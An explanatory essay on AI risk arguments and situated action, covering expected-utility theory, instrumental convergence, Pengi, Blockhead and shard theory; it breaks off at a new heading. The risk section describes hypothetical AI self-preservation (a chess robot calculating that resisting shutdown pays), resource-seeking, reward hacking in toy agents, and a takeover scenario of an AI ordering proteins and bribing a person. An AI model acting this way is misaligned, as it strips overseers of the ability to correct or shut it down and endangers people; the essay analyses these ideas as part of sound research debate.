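# Context-dependent accounts of AI values and their resemblance to situated action

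## What is an expected-utility maximizer, and how does the risk argument use it?

Context-dependent accounts of AI values are theories about what a trained AI system is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. They hold that a system has many tendencies, which different situations set off, rather than a single goal that it consults at every step. Writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) have proposed several such accounts since 2018. The accounts resemble situated action, a view from the 1980s that people and machines work out what to do moment by moment from their circumstances, using plans as one resource.

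The alignment writers disagreed with a picture of advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer, and with an argument that such a machine would probably be a disaster for humanity.

### The rule

Expected utility theory is about choosing when the outcome is uncertain. The chooser has some possible actions, a probability for each outcome given each action, and a number for each outcome, its utility, which measures how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

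EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

The rule is to choose the action with the highest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She values staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

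The order of her preferences does not settle the matter by itself. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 to her instead. She ranks them exactly as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. (Doubling all the utilities, or adding a million to each, would change nothing. The units have no meaning of their own.)

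An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses this way under one fixed utility function. A walker who had the first set of utilities on Monday and the second on Tuesday would take the umbrella one day and leave it the next, given the same forecast. Each choice follows the rule, but no single utility function fits both unless getting wet on Monday and getting wet on Tuesday count as different outcomes.

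Philosophers usually offer expected-utility theory as an account of how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it often fails to predict how people do choose. The argument about AI risk still uses it to predict how machines will choose.

### Planning, maximizing and goal-directedness

Writers in this literature tend to conflate three properties. Planning is an internal process in which a system represents possible courses of action, predicts their outcomes and selects one. Maximizing expected utility is a pattern in a system's choices, whatever produces them. Goal-directedness is a disposition to find new ways to reach an outcome when the usual way is blocked.

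Maximizing is only a pattern in an agent's choices, as an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky shows. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known proponents of the risk argument. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a hospital administrator called Robert who has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves 1, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves 100. If Robert saves as many lives as the money allows, an observer can describe him as paying up to some constant price per life (leaving aside options too large for his budget). Robert need not have any such price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, and nothing on the list falls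 in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

A system can therefore maximize expected utility without planning. In the first umbrella case, leaving the umbrella behind scores 10 times the chance of dry weather, which falls below the 5 for taking it once the chance of rain passes 50%. A gadget that reads the forecast and lights up "take it" above 50% makes the same choices as a maximizer in that small problem, but it doesn't compare outcomes. It isn't goal-directed either, because it won't suggest a raincoat if someone has stolen the umbrella.

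An agent can also plan without maximizing expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Such a traveler could plan each leg skillfully and still drive in circles forever. No utility function fits her preferences, because each city would need a higher utility than the next one in the cycle. Planning doesn't require goal-directedness either. A delivery robot that computes its route each morning but halts at the first closed road is planning, even though it doesn't look for another way to its destination.

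A cheap robot vacuum cleaner is the reverse. It has no map or plan, but it gets past a chair left in its way by turning in a random direction whenever it bumps into something. People are goal-directed without being maximizers. In a well-known experiment, which Yudkowsky retells in adapted form, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × U($1 million) > 0.45 × U($5 million), which contradicts the second preference. Someone with both preferences is therefore not maximizing expected utility, but can still pursue a goal, such as getting to work another way when the bridge is shut.

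Reliability doesn't imply any of the three properties, either. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a machine built from an enormous number of reflexes such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Each reflex is a heuristic, a rule that links a kind of situation to a response without comparing all the outcomes. She suggests that with enough of them, the machine could keep a house tidy. But the machine doesn't search for ways to tidy the house, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ones, or to manage in a house very unlike the one it was built for.

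Some systems do come close to having all three. MIRI's favorite example is the chess program Stockfish. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Stockfish responds to an opponent's obstacles only by changing its plan, and nothing will make it go easy on the other player. It also picks the move it scores highest, within the limits of its search. Much of the dispute is about whether a more general AI would resemble Stockfish in these respects.

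### How a trained system gets its behavior

Stockfish plays a game whose goal its programmers could write down exactly. Most of the systems in the dispute were made differently. They are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic that turn an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers, up to billions of them or more. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little over many examples, in whatever direction improves the output by some measure. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, compares this to designing the principle of evolution. Engineers design the learning procedure, and the procedure produces networks that work well but that nobody fully understands.

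In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a number that the training program computes after the system acts. The system's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. Training changes the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations.

Reward differs from utility. Engineers use reward to change a policy, and they can switch it off when training ends. Training does not write the reward formula into the network as its goal. A utility function describes an agent's preferences, and an observer may or may not be able to find one that fits.

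A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to make it an assistant such as ChatGPT.

### The argument in five premises

Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at the group AI Impacts, set out what she calls the basic case in order to look for holes in it. In Grace's outline, superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. Dividing the first two steps more finely gives this version:

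1. Capable AI systems will be goal-directed.
2. They will approximate expected-utility maximizers.
3. Most utility functions favor gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. Training will not reliably produce the intended utility function.
5. Such systems will be able to prevail over people.

If all five premises are true, people will probably lose control of their future to machines that do not care about them. The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case for premises 2 and 3. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard version of premise 3, and Yudkowsky has argued for all five, focusing on the last two.

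The economic reason for premise 1 is that people will pay for systems that get things done. MIRI's deeper reason is that a long project in a surprising world keeps running into obstacles, so a system that can finish such projects must be good at getting around them and tend to keep going. On MIRI's view, that is roughly what having a goal means. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers. This makes premise 1 true of everything he calls intelligent, but it leaves open how many useful machines will be intelligent in his sense, since some, such as Grace's house-tidying reflexes, would not be.

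Premise 2 rests on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will harm itself by its own standards, like the traveler who burns fuel going from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back. Omohundro grants that markets and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that competitors are already exploiting. But he thinks an AI that could rewrite itself would look for every weakness a competitor might one day exploit and remove each one that did not take too many resources to fix. The limit of that process, in his view, is an expected-utility maximizer.

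Not everyone who worries about AI risk relies on this. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that it saves itself some thinking. He sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove all such inconsistency. Grace, though, thinks the rest of the argument needs premise 2 or something close to it. A system can push toward an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about (she calls such systems pseudo-agents), and taking every opportunity is what makes an innocent-looking goal dangerous.

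Premise 3, known as instrumental convergence, is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same means. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the resulting tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

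Omohundro's example is a robot that only wants to play chess, and the rule from the umbrella case shows why it might resist being switched off. Let the robot's utility be the number of games it will win, and suppose, using invented numbers, that it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. Letting its owner switch it off scores 0. Resisting, with a one in ten chance of success, scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the robot resists, even though it has no fear of death and no dislike of its owner. Now suppose its utility function also subtracts 500 for defying the owner. Resisting then scores 100 − 500 = −400, so the robot lets itself be switched off.

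The second calculation is a simple version of an objection by the philosopher David Thorstad. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The risk argument needs the third. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other goals too. This seems right as far as it goes. It also shows how much premise 3 depends on premise 4, since the robot is safe only if the 500 is actually included in its goals and is large enough.

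A modest goal may not keep a maximizer from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep raising the probability that there are really 32 by recounting, and it can acquire more resources for the checks. Each check is worth less than the last, but unless another action has higher expected utility, the agent carries on where a less thorough one would stop. Some maximizers are exceptions. Grace mentions utility functions that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future, and Bostrom allows that an agent may not gain enough from expansion to justify the resources it takes if it lacks easily obtained technology or has equally powerful rivals.

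Bostrom supports premise 4 with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, making a system smarter will not by itself make it kinder. The rest of the case for premise 4 is about how training goes wrong. Sometimes the reward is a poor measure of what the designers want. Thorstad cites an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the reward is fine but the system learns the wrong lesson from it. One agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in places full of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. MIRI thinks this second kind of failure is more fundamental, and compares it to human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures with a taste for sugar.

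These were simple agents in toy environments, and Thorstad doubts that such failures get worse as systems become more capable. He notes that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned, but nobody need worry about it. He also asked GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best language models when he wrote, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. MIRI responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values. GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that language models understand what people want, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do. Premise 4 as stated also assumes that training gives a network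 some utility function, whether or not it is the intended one, and context-dependent accounts dispute this.

Premise 5 is about capability. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky observes that AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and he sees no reason for machines to stop at the human level in other subjects. He then argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would need only a modest channel to the outside world. His example is a system that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, persuades or bribes somebody to mix the proteins, and so obtains the first of a series of ever more capable microscopic machines. Grace's outline also includes a slower path, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are better than people at getting them. Both paths require the system to be far more capable than people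 and to have aims that conflict with theirs, but not to have a utility function.

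## How did situated action explain competent behavior without a controlling plan?

The risk argument treats competence as choosing good means to an end. Before the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought a machine would do this by constructing a plan and then carrying it out. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, thought this was a mistaken account of how people act. Philip Agre and David Chapman, graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed with her and wrote programs to show that a machine could often do without a plan. In their shared view, called situated action, a plan is only one of the things an agent can use to decide what to do.

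### The planner and the executive

Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, traces the planning idea to the 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. The book argues that a plan controls the order of a person's actions in essentially the way a program controls a computer. It rejects extreme behaviorism, which treated behavior as isolated responses to isolated stimuli.

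AI systems built on this idea consisted of a planner, which contained all the intelligence, and an executive. The planner took a description of the starting situation and a goal, and searched for a sequence of actions that would provably lead from one to the other. The executive then performed the actions in order. In the usual test world, a simulated table with toy blocks, one action might be PUT-ON(A,B), an instruction to put block A on block B. The executive checked the conditions the planner had specified, and if it ran into a problem, it stopped and returned control to the planner.

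In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) gave several reasons to doubt that this kind of planning would work outside a toy world. One was how much computation the search takes. Chapman had proved some discouraging results about this, and they got worse as the descriptions of actions became more realistic.

Another difficulty was that the world changes while the executive is working. If you go to the kitchen to fetch a pen, the door may be closed, or there may be a pen on a desk just outside, in which case you needn't go in. A planner can include a branch for the closed door if its designers thought of closed doors. Opportunities like the pen on the desk are harder to plan for, because almost anything might turn out to be one, and an executive that only checks listed conditions will miss any that aren't on the list.

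A simple executive also needs the planner to specify every detail, and real activity has too many to specify. And the executive has to identify which object in front of it is block A. That is easy if every block has a bar code, but finding the right suitcase at an airport or the right turn on a highway takes work and can draw on anything a person knows.

Planning researchers knew that plans could fail, and some let the executive request a new plan whenever the old one did. Agre and Chapman compared this to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction.

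### The navigators and the photocopier

Suchman's thesis *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) begins with two ways of crossing the open sea, which she takes from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he acts. A navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the western Pacific, sets off toward an island without a charted course. He steers by the wind, waves, current, stars, clouds and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

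Cognitive scientists had taken the European navigator as their model of purposeful action, partly because they could use his plan to explain what he was doing. Suchman argued that all action, planned or not, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, because even the European has to respond to the actual conditions at sea.

Suchman's main evidence came from a large, fairly complicated photocopier, to which its designers had attached a computer meant to act as an expert in using it. The user answered questions on a screen about her originals and the copies she wanted. The program turned her answers into a job specification, looked up a plan for that job, and showed her the plan as instructions, one screen at a time. From then on, the program treated this plan as the user's own. The designers assumed that because she was following the instructions, anything she did would be a step in the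 procedure.

Suchman recorded people using this machine for the first time and analyzed the recordings much as a sociologist would analyze a conversation. The machine had far less information about its user than a conversation partner would. It could detect when someone put documents in a tray, opened or closed a cover, or selected text on the screen, but not when they were looking for a part that an instruction mentioned or deciding what the instruction meant.

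The last instruction on each screen was for an action the machine could detect, and doing it brought up the next screen. The machine might have no record of whether the user had followed the earlier instructions on that screen. Suppose the instructions are to lay a page face down and close the cover, and the machine can detect only whether the cover is closed. A user who lays the page face up and closes the cover still gets the next screen. She takes this as confirmation that she followed both instructions correctly, although the program has recorded only that the cover is closed.

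Suchman thought people would naturally read a machine this way, and cited an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked someone in another room, who they believed was a counselor, yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When one answer contradicted another, they decided that the counselor had changed his mind or had a deeper point in mind.

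In ordinary conversation this habit does little damage, because people keep checking that they understand each other. Suchman describes a study in which instructors explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they started with a minimal description, watched what the learner did, and added more as needed. On audiotape they tended to explain too much, apparently to prevent every possible mistake. Like the instructors making tapes, the copier's designers couldn't watch the person following their instructions, but the machine's changing screens looked like replies.

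Suchman argues that instructions are always incomplete, because the person following them has to connect a general description with particular objects, and no further description can do that for her. Adding sensors to the copier would fix the problem with the face-up page, and probably many other problems, but on Suchman's account it would not make the instructions complete. The copier study illustrates this claim well but cannot establish it for all human action, because it covers one machine and people who were new to it. The general claim depends on the wider sociological work that Suchman draws on.

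### What Suchman did not deny

Suchman thought that plans are useful because they leave things out, though she is sometimes read as saying that people don't plan. She compared plans to maps. A mapmaker can omit most of the terrain because the traveler will be able to see it. A plan is vague for the same reason, since whoever uses it will be able to look around. Afterwards, the plan also gives people a short way to describe what they did, leaving out the actions it never mentioned. In *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices* (2012), a chapter in the second edition of her book, Suchman describes planning as itself a situated activity, something that people do at particular times and places with particular tools.

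Suchman did not think that people just respond to triggers, either. Much of her thesis is about conversation, where the same words can call for different replies and the speakers have to work out together what is going on. A lecturer may go back over the last point if she sees wrinkled brows, or move on to a subtler point than she had planned if she sees nods. Suchman says conversation is more like musicians playing together than like one person's stimulus producing another's response.

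"Triggered, not planned" is a poor summary of Suchman's view, because a fixed list of triggers and responses is specified in advance, just as a plan is. Someone would still have to recognize which trigger was present, and she wanted to explain that kind of recognition. Her theory was mainly about how people make sense of each other, and it leaves out the mental mechanism that makes this possible. Agre and Chapman tried to supply a mechanism for some simpler activities.

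### How Pengi plays

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) described a program that plays the arcade game Pengo. The player controls a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice cubes. When the penguin kicks a cube, it slides in a straight line and kills any bee it hits. Bees can kick cubes too, so the maze keeps changing and there is little time to think.

Pengi has a visual system, a simple motor system that moves the penguin, and a central system that connects the two. The central system is made of combinational logic, circuitry whose output depends only on its present inputs, so it has no memory and no stored list of steps. The visual system has a small memory in the form of markers, which keep track of a few places on the screen. Pengi can therefore act differently when the picture is the same but its markers are in different places.

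A traditional program would give each bee a permanent name, such as BEE-34, and track its location. Pengi instead uses deictic representation, which represents a thing by its relation to the agent and to what the agent is doing. For example, "the bee I am chasing" can be a different bee at different times, and a bee that Pengi was chasing can later become "the bee chasing me", which calls for a different response. Pengi doesn't need a separate rule for each bee or a way to keep track of which is which. Agre thought that permanent identities rarely helped an agent in everyday activity and usually hindered it.

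The central system queries the visual system for particular facts instead of receiving a description of the whole screen. Chapman later described some of these operations in a related program whose visual system is a small subset of Pengi's. The central system can direct the visual system to find an object with certain properties and mark it, move a marker in some direction until it reaches the next object, or report whether two markers are in the same place. Anything without a marker is effectively absent to the central system. In Pengi, such operations produce facts like "the bee I am chasing is running away".

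Agre and Chapman's 1988 paper works through one situation in detail. The penguin is near a bee, but no cube is lined up for the penguin to kick at it. If the penguin kicked one of the cubes from the left, that cube would slide right, stop against a second cube, and be directly in line with the bee. The paper calls the first the projectile cube and the second the stop cube.

Pengi's visual routines first search for a cube lined up with the bee. If one were next to the penguin, with nothing in the way, the circuit would make the penguin kick it. If one were a little farther off, the circuit would move the penguin toward it. In this case there is neither, but the routines find the arrangement of projectile cube and stop cube. That combination of signals makes the circuit send the penguin to the left of the projectile cube.

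Pengi then repeats the process with whatever is on the screen at the next moment. When the penguin is just to the left of the projectile cube, Pengi outputs a kick. The cube slides and stops. A cube is now in line with the bee, which is one of the simpler situations, so Pengi moves the penguin above the cube and has it kick the cube at the bee.

A planner might produce the same four actions: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of it, kick it again. An executive running that plan would make the last kick because it had reached step four. Pengi makes it because a cube is lined up with a bee, and it keeps no record of having arranged this. If the bee wanders off before the last kick, Pengi does something else because its inputs have changed, whereas the executive must have been programmed to check for that.

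Sometimes more than one response makes sense, as when there is a cube worth kicking but a second bee is closing in on the penguin. In a circuit like this, the designers have to settle such conflicts in the wiring, by making one response depend on the absence of the conditions for another. For instance, the circuit uses the trick with two cubes only when no cube is already in line with the bee. Agre's thesis develops a more general version of the idea in a separate program, which uses what he calls running arguments. At every moment the program reconsiders the reasons for and against its options and acts on the result. Starting from nothing each time would be slow, but the reasons usually change little from one moment to the next, so the program keeps a record of them and updates only what has changed.

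Neither system calculates expected utility. Pengi doesn't plan either, at least in the sense of representing possible courses of action and choosing one, although its visual routines do pick out arrangements that predict what will happen. It is still somewhat goal-directed. When one way of killing a bee is blocked, it often finds another, as it did with the two cubes.

Pengi's competence depended on what Agre and Chapman had wired in. They reported that it played "a pretty decent game" and sometimes combined its routines in useful ways they hadn't expected. It also regularly did silly things in situations they hadn't wired it for. Chapman later listed what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi: it can only play Pengo, it doesn't improve with practice, and it fails completely in some kinds of new situation. Pengo is also an easy case in one important respect, because everything the player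 needs to know about is on the screen.

### Two things a plan could be

Agre and Chapman thought plans could still be useful. If Pengo became harder, they wrote, Pengi might need to refer to a plan that explained some tricky situation or which bees to attack first. Pengi would interpret the plan while deciding what to do, as a person interprets spoken instructions. This is the plan-as-communication view. It differs from the plan-as-program view, in which a plan fixes what an executive does, as a program fixes what a computer does.

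Their example is the walk of about three blocks from Agre's apartment in Boston to the subway. They gave three people who didn't know the area one sentence of directions: left out of the door, to the end of the street, straight over Essex Street, left up the hill, then the first right. All three found the station, even though the directions left out several things they had to work out themselves. Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, reaching the street up the hill meant a short detour to the right around a fence, and neither a driveway nor a parking lot counted as the first right. The walkers also had to be ready to disobey the directions where necessary, for example if the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

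Agre and Chapman found the same thing when they videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn left immediately, and nobody treated this as disobedience. Some players went on to the next doorway because turning at once would have meant walking into a wall. Others turned right first to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot them in the back. If there was an obvious right turn but no left one, a player might turn right, assuming her partner had said the wrong word.

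Agre and Chapman suggested that people use their own plans in much the same way. They thought the ability to plan grows out of using language in shared activity, and they had made a similar claim about abstract reasoning in an earlier paper.

This convincingly describes how people follow directions, but it relies on an intelligent user to explain how the plan works. A computer program can't yet count on someone else's good sense about slush, so the difficulty that planning researchers had assigned to the planner now falls to the user. Agre and Chapman more or less admitted this when they called their ideas starting points and said that many of the technical questions they raised were still ill-defined.

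### Are there too many situations?

The most direct attack on Pengi was mathematical. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, criticized programs that look up what to do in a universal plan, a kind of table that lists an action for every situation. Ginsberg counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan, one that gives the right action in many situations but not all.

Suppose a machine describes its situation by *n* features, each either present or absent. The table then needs an entry for each of the 2^*n* possible situations. With 20 features that is 1,048,576 entries, which is manageable, but with 100 it is about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to complete the table.

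Storing the table more cleverly won't help in general. Even with only two possible actions, there are 2^(2^*n*) ways to assign actions to situations. A description *k* bits long can pick out at most 2^*k* of them, so most assignments need a description of nearly 2^*n* bits. Ginsberg concluded that a machine cannot rely on stored responses alone and has to work some things out when they come up.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, accepted the mathematics but denied that it applied to Pengi. The argument is about arbitrary assignments of actions to situations. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because the number of possible pictures is exponential in the number of pixels, and it would also rule out processing business records. These tasks are possible because they have structure. A rule that tests three of 100 binary features and ignores the rest covers 2^97 situations,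 an eighth of the total, but takes up hardly any space.

Chapman also pointed out that Pengi has some memory. A universal plan always gives the same action for the same sensor readings, but Pengi can put a marker somewhere, look at something else and come back. He cited a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry needed for some visual tasks from exponential in the number of pixels to linear. For the same reason, he objected when people called Pengi reactive.

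Ginsberg had suggested that universal plans couldn't handle a puzzle in which the player stacks lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman then built Blockhead, a program that solves a more general version, in which it copies any stack of lettered blocks it is given as a model. He ran it with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10^56, ways. Blockhead's central system had 152 logic gates.

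Blockhead puts a marker on the bottom block of the model stack and reads its letter. It finds another block with that letter and puts a second marker there. It puts a third marker at the top of the pile containing the second block. If the second and third markers are in different places, other blocks are on top of the one it needs, so it moves the top block to the table and checks again. When the block is clear, Blockhead adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up by one block. It stops when the first marker is over empty space. The program never needs to represent what the other 40-odd blocks are or what order they are in, only whether any are on top of the block it needs.

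The demonstration had limits, and Chapman stated the main ones. Blockhead's visual system was supposed to work from images, but it actually read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation, which spared it the hard parts of seeing. He wrote the program in a day and called the problem trivial. (This was partly his point, since he thought that any good design ought to find it trivial.)

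Chapman clearly won the argument about Pengi. The counting argument rules out a table for a complicated world if the right actions follow no pattern, but it doesn't rule out a small circuit when they do. Blockhead doesn't show, however, that most worthwhile tasks have a pattern that a small circuit can exploit. Chapman himself wrote that many tasks require making and using plans, and that he didn't yet know how to study them. So Ginsberg still has a reasonable point about tasks where the right action depends on many features together, in ways nobody has worked out beforehand.

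### Is it all symbols anyway?

The second objection came from defenders of traditional AI. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, argued that Pengi and similar systems were not an alternative to it. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had developed with Allen Newell the theory that intelligence depends on manipulating symbols. A symbol, in this sense, is a pattern that stands for something and that a system can store and compare with other patterns. It needn't be a word, and the system needn't be conscious of it.

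By this definition, Pengi contains many symbols. Agre and Chapman had emphasized that "the bee I am chasing" doesn't name any particular bee. Vera and Simon replied that ordinary expressions such as "that bee" or "she" don't permanently name anything either, and nobody denies that they are symbols. Pengi's markers are also symbols, because they are not attached to the objects on the screen and so must be representations inside the program.

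Vera and Simon also showed that a conventional symbolic program could act without a plan. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution keeps a list of goals in memory. For example, moving three disks requires first moving the top two out of the way, which in turn requires first moving the top one.

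Their alternative program checks the pegs before every move. It picks the largest disk that isn't yet on the third peg and tries to move it there. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disk it can move. At the start of a three-disk puzzle, the medium disk blocks the large one and should go to the middle peg, but the small disk blocks the medium one, so the program moves the small disk to the third peg. It holds one goal at a time, with no list of goals, and if somebody rearranges the disks, it carries on from the new position. The description "the largest disk not on the goal peg" is very much like "the bee I am chasing".

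Vera and Simon were harder on Suchman, whose book used the example of someone planning a canoe route through rapids. She wrote that when you actually handle the boat, you "effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. Vera and Simon found this hard to reconcile with experience. They argued that canoeists who can't generally follow their planned route shouldn't be on that river, and that stunt performers often say nearly all of the work is in the planning. In their view, a good plan for rapids includes a broad path and ways of getting back to it after avoiding a rock.

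This is a fair criticism of the example taken by itself. But Suchman had also said, as Vera and Simon acknowledged, that a plan can put you in the best position to use your skills. The plan they defend, a broad path that the canoeist fits to the water as she goes, is close to Suchman's idea of a plan as a map, and a simple executive could not carry it out.

*Cognitive Science* published Vera and Simon's article and replies by Agre, by Suchman, by James Greeno and Joyce Moore, and by William Clancey. In his reply, *Situated Action* (1993), Clancey objected to how broadly Vera and Simon used the word "symbol". They had counted as symbol systems even some simple robots, built by Rodney Brooks, that wandered around an office and avoided obstacles. If the term is that broad, Clancey argued, it also covers vending machines, cats and people, and calling something a symbol system explains little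 about how it works. He thought Vera and Simon had confused symbols that a person interprets with patterns that a scientist finds in the brain. A person reading a map treats its marks as standing for streets. A scientist may find brain patterns that correspond to things in the world, but it doesn't follow that the brain reads those patterns as the person reads the map. A symbolic model can describe what people do very well without being the mechanism that makes them do it. Clancey added that situated action did not reject planning or representation, and was trying to explain how people create and use them.

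Vera and Simon were right on the narrow question of whether Pengi uses symbols, because it has internal representations and these are symbols by their definition. But this doesn't make Pengi a planner. Their own Tower of Hanoi program shows that whether a system uses symbols has little to do with whether it plans. Clancey's question was about what happens in brains, which neither program could show.

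Vera and Simon also had evidence that planning and situated action can work together. One version of Navlab, a self-driving vehicle, used a neural network that was good at following the road but could not choose turns to reach a destination. A separate program with a map took over when the vehicle had to decide where to turn. Navlab suggests that Chapman was too quick to dismiss such hybrids in his reply to Ginsberg, where he argued that they would combine the worst features of both approaches.

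People also seem to mix looking at the current situation with planning ahead. When Simon and others watched people solve the Tower of Hanoi, beginners often used something like the method of looking at the pegs before each move. As they improved, they tended to start planning how to move whole stacks of disks.

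## How does shard theory say values form and produce action?

Agre and Chapman wired Pengi's responses in by hand, and Pengi did not improve with practice. Shard theory is an account of how a learner could acquire responses that depend on the situation, and how planning could develop from them. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published it in 2022. The theory was mainly about how people come to value things, but Pope and Turner believed that the brain learns in much the same way as neural networks, so they expected to learn something about AI from it too.

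A shard is a context-activated influence on decisions, formed by past reinforcement. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, a reward center in her brain responds, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. She becomes more likely to think and act in these ways in similar situations. Pope and Turner call such influences values, including those that concern fruit juice.

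Shard theory makes three assumptions about the brain. The cortex starts out more or less random, without built-in knowledge. It learns by predicting what it will sense next, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. It also learns from reward, which comes from fairly simple circuits specified by the genes, such as one that responds to sugar. On this view, the genes can't directly specify a fear of death, because they would have to connect it to the idea of death, and where a particular brain will store that idea is unpredictable.

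### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The taste of sugar triggers reward, and the baby's brain strengthens whatever produced the movements that led to the reward. After a while she grabs juice whenever she sees it. This is a heuristic, since she doesn't compare grabbing the juice with anything else she could do.

Meanwhile she is learning to predict the world and begins to keep track of things she can't see. Suppose there is juice behind her and she happens to turn around. Seeing it sets off the old reflex, and she drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so she becomes more likely to turn around when she believes there is juice behind her. Her response now depends on her model of the room and not just on what she can see.

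The baby next learns to plan. She can already predict what many of her own movements will do, so a rule such as "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it" will often lead to reward, and her brain will strengthen it. Rules like this make up a crude planner because they choose actions by their predicted results. Pengi had no such planner, whereas shard theory includes one that the baby builds from simpler habits.

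By this time she also has other shards, perhaps for toys and friendly adults. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult, she would get neither, so reinforcement tends to remove this dithering. The planner has to settle on a plan. Pope and Turner use the metaphor of shards bidding for plans, meaning that when the juice shard is active, the baby is more likely to carry out a plan that she predicts will lead to juice.

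A shard acts only in ways that reinforcement has shaped. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to go and get some, her juice shard will tend to bring up that memory. It won't make her any more likely to think of a trick that has never occurred to her. Most shards don't plan. Pope and Turner thought that most were optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

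The baby is now goal-directed about juice. If the pouch isn't in its usual place, she can look elsewhere. In shard theory, then, she can plan and pursue goals, but she doesn't maximize expected utility under one fixed utility function.

### The same options, different choices

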